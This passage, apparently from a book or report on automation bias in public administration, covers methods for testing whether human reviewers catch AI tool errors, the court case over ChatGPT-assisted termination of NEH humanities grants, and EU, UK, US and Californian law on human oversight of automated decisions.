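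Logged review time is most useful as a minimum, to identify reviews too short to have covered the whole file. A 40-page file with 300 words a page takes about 48 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the log shows three minutes, the reviewer didn't read the whole file, although they may have checked the two pages that mattered. A log of 48 minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer read the file, because it may have been open while they were away.

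A record that the reviewer opened the source is better evidence of a real review. A clerk who never opened page 31 of the eviction file cannot have checked the postmark there, so it helps to log the pages staff open as well as the files. But opening a page takes only a second, and staff who know that managers count clicks will open pages whether or not they read them.

Reasons are informative if reviewers write them in their own words. A reason that mentions a fact the tool left out shows that somebody read the file, which a copy of the tool's explanation does not. The office should ask for the same short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. If only disagreement requires a reason, as with HUD's deregulation tool, the extra writing discourages reviewers from disagreeing.

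### Why agreement proves little

How often reviewers overrule a tool means little unless the office also knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool is wrong in 500 of 10,000 files and reviewers overrule it 50 times. Even if they were right every time, 450 errors passed. If only 25 were corrections and the other 25 replaced right answers with wrong ones, the office still makes 500 wrong decisions, the same number as with no review.

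If the tool is wrong in only 50 of 10,000 files, the same 50 overrulings could mean that reviewers corrected every error. To tell these situations apart, the office has to estimate the tool's error rate by checking its output on a random sample of files against reference labels.

With that estimate, it can also check individual reviewers. If the tool is wrong in 5% of files, the chance that 60 randomly assigned files contain no error is about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰). At the same error rate, a reviewer who has handled 400 files without overruling the tool has probably accepted about 20 wrong answers. But frequent overruling doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful, since some people just dislike the tool.

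### Planted errors

An office can plant errors in the tool's output and measure how many the reviewers catch. Staff take closed files with known answers, add an error to the tool's output in each, and put the files in the ordinary queue. The error might be a wrong recommendation, a quotation from an expired provision, or a missing flag on a document that needs one. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of these files and withdraws each one before a decision takes effect.

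Suppose reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, or 60%. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) = 0.068

Reviewers probably catch between 53% and 67% of the tool's errors. If the tool makes 500 real errors a year, they would miss about 200, and plausibly anywhere from 165 to 235. The range should be wider if only a few reviewers handled all the test files, because one careless person could then account for many of the misses.

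The estimate holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. In the emissions experiment, wrong digits were much easier to catch than errors of definition, so an office that plants only wrong digits will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. It could plant 50 errors of each of four types, but the margin of error for each type would then be about 14 percentage points. The office also has to count how often reviewers reject correct output, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 200 errors.

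To test what a filter leaves out, the office still needs a random sample of the unflagged pile.

### Decisions made without the tool

In a blind second decision, another official decides the same file without seeing the tool's output or the first official's decision. Suppose an office does this for 300 files. The second official's decision differs from the tool's output on 40 of them, and the first official, who saw that output, had agreed with it on 34 of those.

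This suggests that the tool had a strong influence, but the tool may have been right. A senior official therefore judges the 40 files without knowing where each answer came from. If the second official was right on 18, and the first had followed the tool on 14 of those, over-reliance may have caused up to 14 errors in the 300 decisions, or about 5%. The real figure is probably lower, because officials also disagree when neither has a tool. To estimate how much lower, the office would need two blind decisions on some of the files. At 20 minutes each, 300 blind decisions take 100 hours.

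An office can also work without the tool for a while and compare the results. Switching it off on randomly chosen days is better than switching it off for a month, when the mix of cases might be unusual. The comparison can reveal a general shift, such as more refusals, that nobody would notice in a single file. But the office needs about 2,900 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 23%. Managers also learn whether staff can still do the work when the tool breaks down.

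### Testing staff fairly

Two hundred test files at 20 minutes each take 67 hours, plus the time to prepare them. That is 2% of the 3,333 hours that 10,000 real files would take, so the test adds little work. Deceiving staff is the harder problem. The office should tell them in advance that some files contain planted errors, without saying which. The warning may make them more careful, which is welcome, but the result then applies only to reviewers who expect a test, so the office has to keep planting errors for as long as it relies on that result.

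It would be unfair to rank individual reviewers by their results, because the score of someone who catches 6 of 10 planted errors has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. Punishing people for misses would also encourage them to reject good advice. If reviewers have four minutes for a 55-page file, a poor result probably reflects the workload, and managers should look at that first.

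The office should never plant an error in a live case, because a slip could cause an applicant to lose a benefit or a home.

### The humanities grants case

In May 2026 a US federal court ruled on a review that had nearly all the warning signs described above. In early April 2025, DOGE staff had terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public programmes. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what the staff did.

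An NEH application normally goes through expert reviewers, agency staff and an outside council before the agency's chair decides. One senior official could recall only a couple of grant terminations in about two decades, and those involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff then rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had experience with grants or with judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad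 Grants".

After the agency handed over its ratings, Fox gave ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, 1,162 short grant descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a "Yes" or "No" and a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money was left.

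| Project | Part of ChatGPT's reason for "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture" |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | the "well-being of pre-health students" |

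A reader could have rejected these reasons without opening an application. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox wanted and answered accordingly. That is possible, but the prompt alone could explain the results. Almost any humanities project has some connection with inclusion if the term is left undefined, and the words "at all" meant that even the slightest connection counted. ChatGPT did sometimes return "No", for example for a project in which veterans and residents of West Texas would discuss war literature, but it returned "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans.

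The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, gives a longer version of the prompt that also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description" (ACLS, 2026). Two of the answers quoted in the ruling contain those phrases, so either Fox used more than one version of the prompt or he left even obvious slips uncorrected.

### ChatGPT's labels and the staff's ratings

According to McMahon, Fox used ChatGPT on grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A", so each "Yes" for one of these grants contradicted a staff rating. ACLS reports that Fox marked as DEI any grant that staff had flagged as potentially promoting DEI or gender ideology, which meant a low rating counted as much as a high one. A grant could avoid the DEI label only if both the staff and ChatGPT cleared it, and neither could correct the other's false positives.

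The ruling doesn't give a count of how often the staff and ChatGPT disagreed. ACLS lists both the staff's spreadsheet and ChatGPT's answers among the court exhibits, so someone could compare them grant by grant. A disagreement still wouldn't prove ChatGPT wrong, because the staff graded how strong a connection was, while Fox asked ChatGPT only whether there was one.

The closest thing to an expert second reading was testimony from Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair at the time. Lawyers showed him examples, and he testified that he saw no DEI in a project to digitise African American newspapers or in one to digitise books with movable flaps. He also said that ChatGPT's reason mischaracterised the book project. The examples were selected, so his answers don't give an error rate.

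DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, added McDonald's signature and sent them. He did not know that ChatGPT had produced the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. A log of McDonald's reading time and clicks would not have shown the main problem, that his objections changed nothing. An office should therefore also record what happens after a reviewer objects.

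### The ruling and the appeal

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees for three reasons: the terminations penalised private speech for its viewpoint, they classified grants by traits such as race, sex and religion, and no law gave DOGE the power to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from ending the grants again on the same or similar grounds, but did not order it to pay out the money.

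The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, and Fox had called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results, and Fox had pasted ChatGPT's reasons word for word into his lists. Neither Fox nor the government identified any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. This is strong evidence against the "intermediary step" account, since the government had a clear incentive to find an example.

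The judge did not decide whether it was arbitrary to terminate grants without considering each one, so her ruling sets no general standard for how closely an official must check a tool's output.

The plaintiffs filed their own appeal in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. It concerns closed NEH offices and programmes, and the appeal court was due to hear it on 29 May 2026 (ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026)). It does not challenge the findings about the grants, which only an appeal by the government could overturn. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear a dispute over DEI-related research grants at the University of California (CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*), but such a refusal sets no precedent.

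### Automation bias or a justification

Fox and Cavanaugh showed automation bias if they gave ChatGPT's answers too much weight. They may instead have already decided to end the grants and wanted reasons, in which case training them to distrust the tool would have saved few grants. Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish these explanations.

| Evidence | Suggests automation bias | Suggests a justification | What happened at the NEH |
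|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Officials form a view after seeing the output | A target or list exists first | Fox's keyword lists came first |
| Answers that favour keeping a grant | Officials follow them too | Officials ignore them | DOGE also terminated grants without a DEI label |
| An expert's objection | Officials look again | Officials proceed anyway | Fox and Cavanaugh rejected it |
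| A repeat without the tool | Decisions change | Decisions stay the same | No such test in the ruling |

The second row is probably the most informative, because a person who trusts a tool too much should follow it both when it flags a grant and when it doesn't. DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, of which 1,057 were terminated as DEI, according to the ruling. That leaves about 420 on the lists without the DEI label. DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, so roughly nine in ten unlabelled grants (420 of 460) were on the lists anyway. The counts are approximate and come from different documents, but they suggest that ChatGPT's answers made little difference to whether a grant was cancelled.

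The testimony supports the same conclusion. Fox said he wanted to "isolate" more grants to terminate, and McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate".

Automation bias may still have affected the labels. It is hard to believe Fox would have marked a Dutch colonial house as DEI by himself, and the description that contradicted ChatGPT was in the same spreadsheet. He also defended some labels under oath, agreeing, for instance, that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". He may have always held that view, or adopted it after reading ChatGPT's reason. To find out, somebody would have had to ask him to label a sample of grants before he saw ChatGPT's answers, then compare the two sets.

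Investigators can apply these tests only if the office keeps dated prompts, every answer (including each "No"), all drafts of the list and any objections. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed that anyone had used AI. It handed over about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record, but automatic deletion had already erased some messages between officials.

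## What the law requires of officials who rely on a tool

In the humanities grants case, a DOGE employee defended ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step" towards a decision. Many public bodies could describe their own tools that way, often with more justification. The description matters because most legal duties apply to decisions. The decision-maker has to consider the evidence, give reasons and face an appeal, duties that usually don't fall on whoever prepares the file. If officials sign whatever a tool proposes, its output is in effect the decision.

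Legislators have mostly regulated automated decisions more strictly than human ones. In *Automation bias in public administration*, Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue from law and psychology that this distinction is untenable because so many public decisions involve both people and automated tools. Courts and regulators still have to apply the distinction, so they need a way to tell when a tool's preparatory output has become the decision.

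### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually demand that a human intervene, and can contest the result.

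European data protection regulators said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, so an official's signature alone does not exempt a decision from the rule on "solely" automated decisions. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. It held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. In the case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whom to lend to. But according to the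 German court that had referred the case, banks refused consumer loans almost every time the score was too low.

The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank would have to explain a score it didn't understand, and SCHUFA, which did understand it, would have no duty to explain it. The same gap could arise between a ministry and the company that supplies its tool. In a 2025 ruling about a phone company that had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that giving them a formula is not enough.

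### A flag, a ranking and a summary

The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score and a private contract, so how it applies to document triage is partly a guess. It doesn't apply to a tool that searches only statutes, because Article 22 protects people whose personal data is processed.

A flag is the closest match to a credit score. If a tool marks benefit claims as "ineligible" and officials refuse nearly all of them, a court could well find that the officials draw strongly on the flag. It might reach a different conclusion about unflagged claims if officials examine those in full. A flag that only points to a missing payslip is less likely to count, because the official can look for the payslip and the claimant can send it.

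Even without relying on SCHUFA, a ranking can itself be the decision. If a fund receives 5,000 applications and its staff read only the 500 that a tool ranks highest, no person has considered the other 4,500. If staff eventually read every application, the ranking determines only how long each one waits. Whether a delay is "similarly significant" would depend on the case. A week's delay matters far more to a tenant facing eviction on Friday than to someone who wants a parking permit.

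A summary is the hardest output to bring under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it proposes no outcome. An official who reads only the summary still has to decide whether to grant the claim. Other parts of the GDPR are more useful here, since they require personal data to be accurate and let people request a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected.

The phrase "draws strongly" also leaves open how to measure a tool's influence. The German court relied on how often a low score and a refusal went together, but agreement is weak evidence of influence. Suppose officials refuse 97 of 100 flagged claims. If colleagues who judge the same claims without the flag refuse 90, the flag added a net 7 refusals, but if they refuse 40, it added a net 57. To show that its officials decide for themselves, an office would therefore need blind second decisions, which few offices collect.

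### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates tools by their intended purpose. It allows "high-risk" systems but sets requirements for them, including testing, documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and several of them cover document triage:

- helping a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case
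- assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services
- helping authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
- evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The tool must also meet at least one of four conditions:

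- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

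A tool that profiles people, meaning it uses their data to evaluate them personally, can never qualify for the exemption. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, an article by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, gives further examples of exempt work, including reorganising information and supplying references to relevant rules, as long as the tool does not assess the individual case.

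Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot obtain the exemption from high-risk classification just by requiring a person to review the output. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the tool's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A provider also cannot avoid the classification by splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately, because regulators will assess them together whenever their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, so the final wording may differ.

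Applied to tools like those in earlier chapters, the draft would probably give the following results if authorities in the EU used them.

| Tool | On the high-risk list? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts court papers by document type | Possibly | Probably |
| VICTOR, if a settled theme sends an appeal back | Yes | Probably not, because the theme can largely decide the appeal |
| Default Assistant | Yes | Probably not, because it recommends an answer on each legal requirement |
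| Asylum interview summariser | Yes | Doubtful, because the summary shapes how the official examines the claim |
| STARA, listing reporting duties for a city | No | Not needed |

The exemption for preparatory tasks has a weakness for triage, because searching and indexing can affect a case without expressing a view on it. If a search tool fails to retrieve the postmarked envelope in the eviction file, the court may never learn that the landlord sued too early. The draft addresses this in part by removing the exemption from preparatory functions that structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. But a supplier could still argue that a plain search tool has no such influence, and nobody would see the missed pages needed to rebut that argument.

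#### When the rules apply

The rules for the Annex III list do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, when most of the rest of the Act took effect, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July.

| Rules | Date of application |
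|---|---|
| Most of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to deal with high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply.

Legislators said that one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to a timeline updated that month by the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendments only bought time. Offices could use that time to find out whether their reviewers can do what the Act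 will require.

#### The duty to guard against automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate provision requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

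Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. Students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite a warning, and training about automation bias did not reduce omission errors. A supplier might satisfy a lenient reading of Article 14 by putting a warning on the screen, even if the warning changed no decisions. But the Act also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could read it more strictly and ask for test results showing that they can.

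Article 14 also deals mainly with output that people can see, such as a wrong flag that a clerk can reverse. When the system misses a defect, there is no flag to reverse. The Act's accuracy rules are more useful for these omissions because providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. But a system can have high accuracy and still miss defects, as in the Los Angeles trial, so a buyer should ask specifically for recall.

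The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty, which had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Organisations now only have to take measures to support its development. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The change probably matters less than the workload, because even a well-trained lawyer cannot read a 55-page file in four minutes.

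### The UK test and the asylum tools

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

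The Act also reverses the default, so organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means if they tell people, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, which many asylum files contain.

The meaningful involvement test improves on "solely" because it depends on the quality of the official's involvement, but it works best for tools that propose an outcome. If an official approves 100 recommendations in ten minutes, the case for meaningful involvement is weak. The test is harder to apply when an official decides an asylum claim from a summary that left out the decisive fact. The official has still thought about the case and reached a conclusion, so the involvement may well be meaningful in law.

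Ordinary public law gives asylum claimants better arguments. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* describes an 84-page opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which Open Rights Group commissioned. The lawyers point out that both Home Office tools write new text instead of just indexing the sources, and so may filter out crucial information. They see several ways in which this could be unlawful:

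- **Fairness:** claimants have a right to know that the ministry is using AI on their claims, and to see the summary.
- **Relevant evidence:** an official who relies on the summary may fail to consider something in the transcript.
- **Mistakes of fact:** a decision may rest on an error in the summary.
- **Duty of inquiry:** the ministry may have done too little to establish how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions, and whether it could save the same time without AI. This duty takes its name from *Tameside*, a 1976 case about a minister who had intervened in a council's school plans.
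- **Data protection and equality:** the ministry has not published an equality assessment, and the summaries contain sensitive personal data.

The government still says that caseworkers make every decision and must read all the claimant's evidence. If they do both, that answers the argument about relevant evidence and much of the argument about mistakes, but the ministry's evaluation did not test whether they do.

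The fairness argument seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on what any official did. Showing claimants their summaries would also be a small burden for the ministry. The argument about inquiry is now stronger, because the opinion relied on the pilot's error rate and specialists later failed a much larger share of summaries from live use. Still, the opinion was written for a campaigning client, and a court could reach a different conclusion.

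### Reasons and comments in US rulemaking

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The main constraint on federal agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that wants to make or repeal a rule normally has to publish a proposal, let the public comment, consider the comments, answer the significant ones and explain its final choice. Courts can overturn a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court applied this standard to a repeal and required the agency to connect the facts it found with the choice it made.

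None of this bars an agency from using software to prepare a decision. In a 1936 case about livestock market charges, the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", but accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence first. A later ruling in the same dispute made the principle hard to enforce by setting a rule under which courts do not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. A challenger therefore rarely learns whether anyone read the file, and the testimony in the humanities grants case was exceptional.

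The disputes of 2026 mostly concern public comments. According to a Bloomberg report excerpted by SEJ, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida objects that people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports similar concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to defend.

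An agency has to justify its rule, but it doesn't have to explain how the software sorted the comments, just as it didn't have to explain how junior staff reached their decisions when they did the sorting. The risk is greater if the software also writes the justification. SweetREX was designed to draft repeal documents, and an agency that adopted such a draft would have to defend every reason in it as its own. SweetREX's instructions also fit poorly with the law, because staff were asked to justify keeping a regulation, while courts require agencies to justify repealing it.

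Sorting comments by sentiment creates a more practical legal risk. An agency may adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, but it must answer the serious objections. A label such as "opposes" can hide a technical objection that the agency has to address, like the engineer's in the earlier example.

If an agency relies on a tool to sort public comments and misses an engineer's objection, the engineer can see that the final rule ignores it, whereas most omission errors go unnoticed. The engineer can often go to court, which gives agencies a legal reason to check samples of the sorted comments before they publish the rule.

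### California's SB 574

In 2026 California enacted SB 574, a law on generative AI in legal work. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), does not bar judges from delegating decisions to AI, though some accounts say it does. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, described the bill as containing such a ban.

| Who | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | Not to delegate the practice of law to generative AI; to take reasonable steps to verify its output; to disclose its use in all documents they submit to a court |
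| Arbitrators | Not to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI; to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record |
| Judges | Nothing directly; the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, must revisit its existing standard |

Until the summer, California's SB 574 included a stricter rule for judges. They would have had to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped with research or drafting, had relied on generative AI for a ruling, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July. Legislators agreed to replace this duty with a review of the judicial standard every two years, and the final text also dropped the two-year interval. The Assembly passed the bill by 75 votes to 0 on 31 August, according to Farella Braun + Martel's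 *SB 574 Advances* (2026), and it became law on 30 September.

The existing standard, 10.80, is advisory. Judges "should" take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material that others prepare for them, and consider whether to disclose AI use in content for the public. A separate rule for court staff (California Courts, 2025) requires a label on a work for the public only if the final version consists entirely of AI output. Judges therefore need not tell lawyers that they used AI, although lawyers in California must tell judges.

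The Los Angeles court is already testing an AI clerk for judges made by the company Learned Hand. The R Street Institute argues that disclosing AI use adds little, because lawyers have to be accurate whatever tools they use. It also reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants noticed invented quotations and misstated cases. Those litigants could find the errors without disclosure because the errors were visible in the rulings. If an AI clerk left a document out of its summary of the file, the parties would have much less reason to suspect it, so disclosure would help them more.

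The ban on delegation is also unclear. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the ban as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over" core legal work, which would still allow most AI-assisted drafting. Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm, likewise expects the ban to change little in practice. The rule for arbitrators uses the stricter words "any part", so an arbitrator who reads an AI summary instead of the evidence might well break it. Software that only ranks documents can hide a document just as effectively as a summary can, but using it probably wouldn't break the rule, because the law covers only AI that generates content.

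### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

All of these laws rely to some degree on a person who checks the tool. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that do so and argued that they rest on a false assumption. His argument has three steps:

1. The policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
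2. Research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, override right advice, and may do both in discriminatory ways.
3. The policies therefore provide a false sense of security. They legitimise flawed tools, and they shift the blame for errors from the agencies and vendors that chose the tool to the staff who operate it.

Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had sentenced him with the help of a risk score whose method was a trade secret. In 2016, the state's Supreme Court allowed such scores, largely because the judge had discretion to disagree with them, but it required written warnings about their limits.

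Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that people can carry out whatever oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case before approving the tool.

The experiments partly support his second step. Most participants in the emissions study missed errors that required them to apply a definition, and many people in the Agudo experiments abandoned a correct judgment after seeing a wrong rating. The support is strongest for omission errors, because people cannot check a document they never see. But "cannot" is too strong as a general claim, because people caught most wrong digits in the emissions study and most of the Default Assistant's mistakes in the Los Angeles trial. People seem able to oversee a tool when the evidence is one click away and they have time to look.

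A defender of oversight rules can also reply that officials who use a tool should be compared with officials who have none. As the example with the 90% accurate tool showed, officials can accept much of a tool's wrong advice and still decide better than they did without it. This is a good reply where tests have found such a gain, as they did for students using the Default Assistant, but a ministry that has never measured its own tool's effect can't rely on it.

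Others would defend human oversight for reasons besides catching errors. A named official can hear an objection, show mercy and answer to a court, and people may have a right to that even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. The experiments can't refute this argument, because it concerns what governments owe people. But it applies only if the official has real power to change the result. The acting head of the humanities endowment lacked that power when DOGE rejected his recommendation.

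There is less evidence for Green's third step. The survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that a token review can increase public confidence, as Green fears. But these experiments did not test whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse tools.

His criticism also applies more to Article 22 and the UK test than to the AI Act. Under the first two, human involvement takes a decision out of the special rules, so an office has a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer achieves nothing. The criticism applies less to the AI Act because the Commission's draft would not let human review alone take a tool off the high-risk list, and because providers have to meet standards for accuracy as well as oversight.

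Green's alternative also has problems. An agency could treat the required justification as another form to fill in, and public review works only if the reviewers understand what they are approving, which San Francisco's supervisors struggled to do with their ordinance. The demand for evidence is still the most useful part of the proposal, and an agency can adopt it without a new law. Before relying on its own reviewers as a safeguard, the agency can plant errors in closed files and publish the share they catch.
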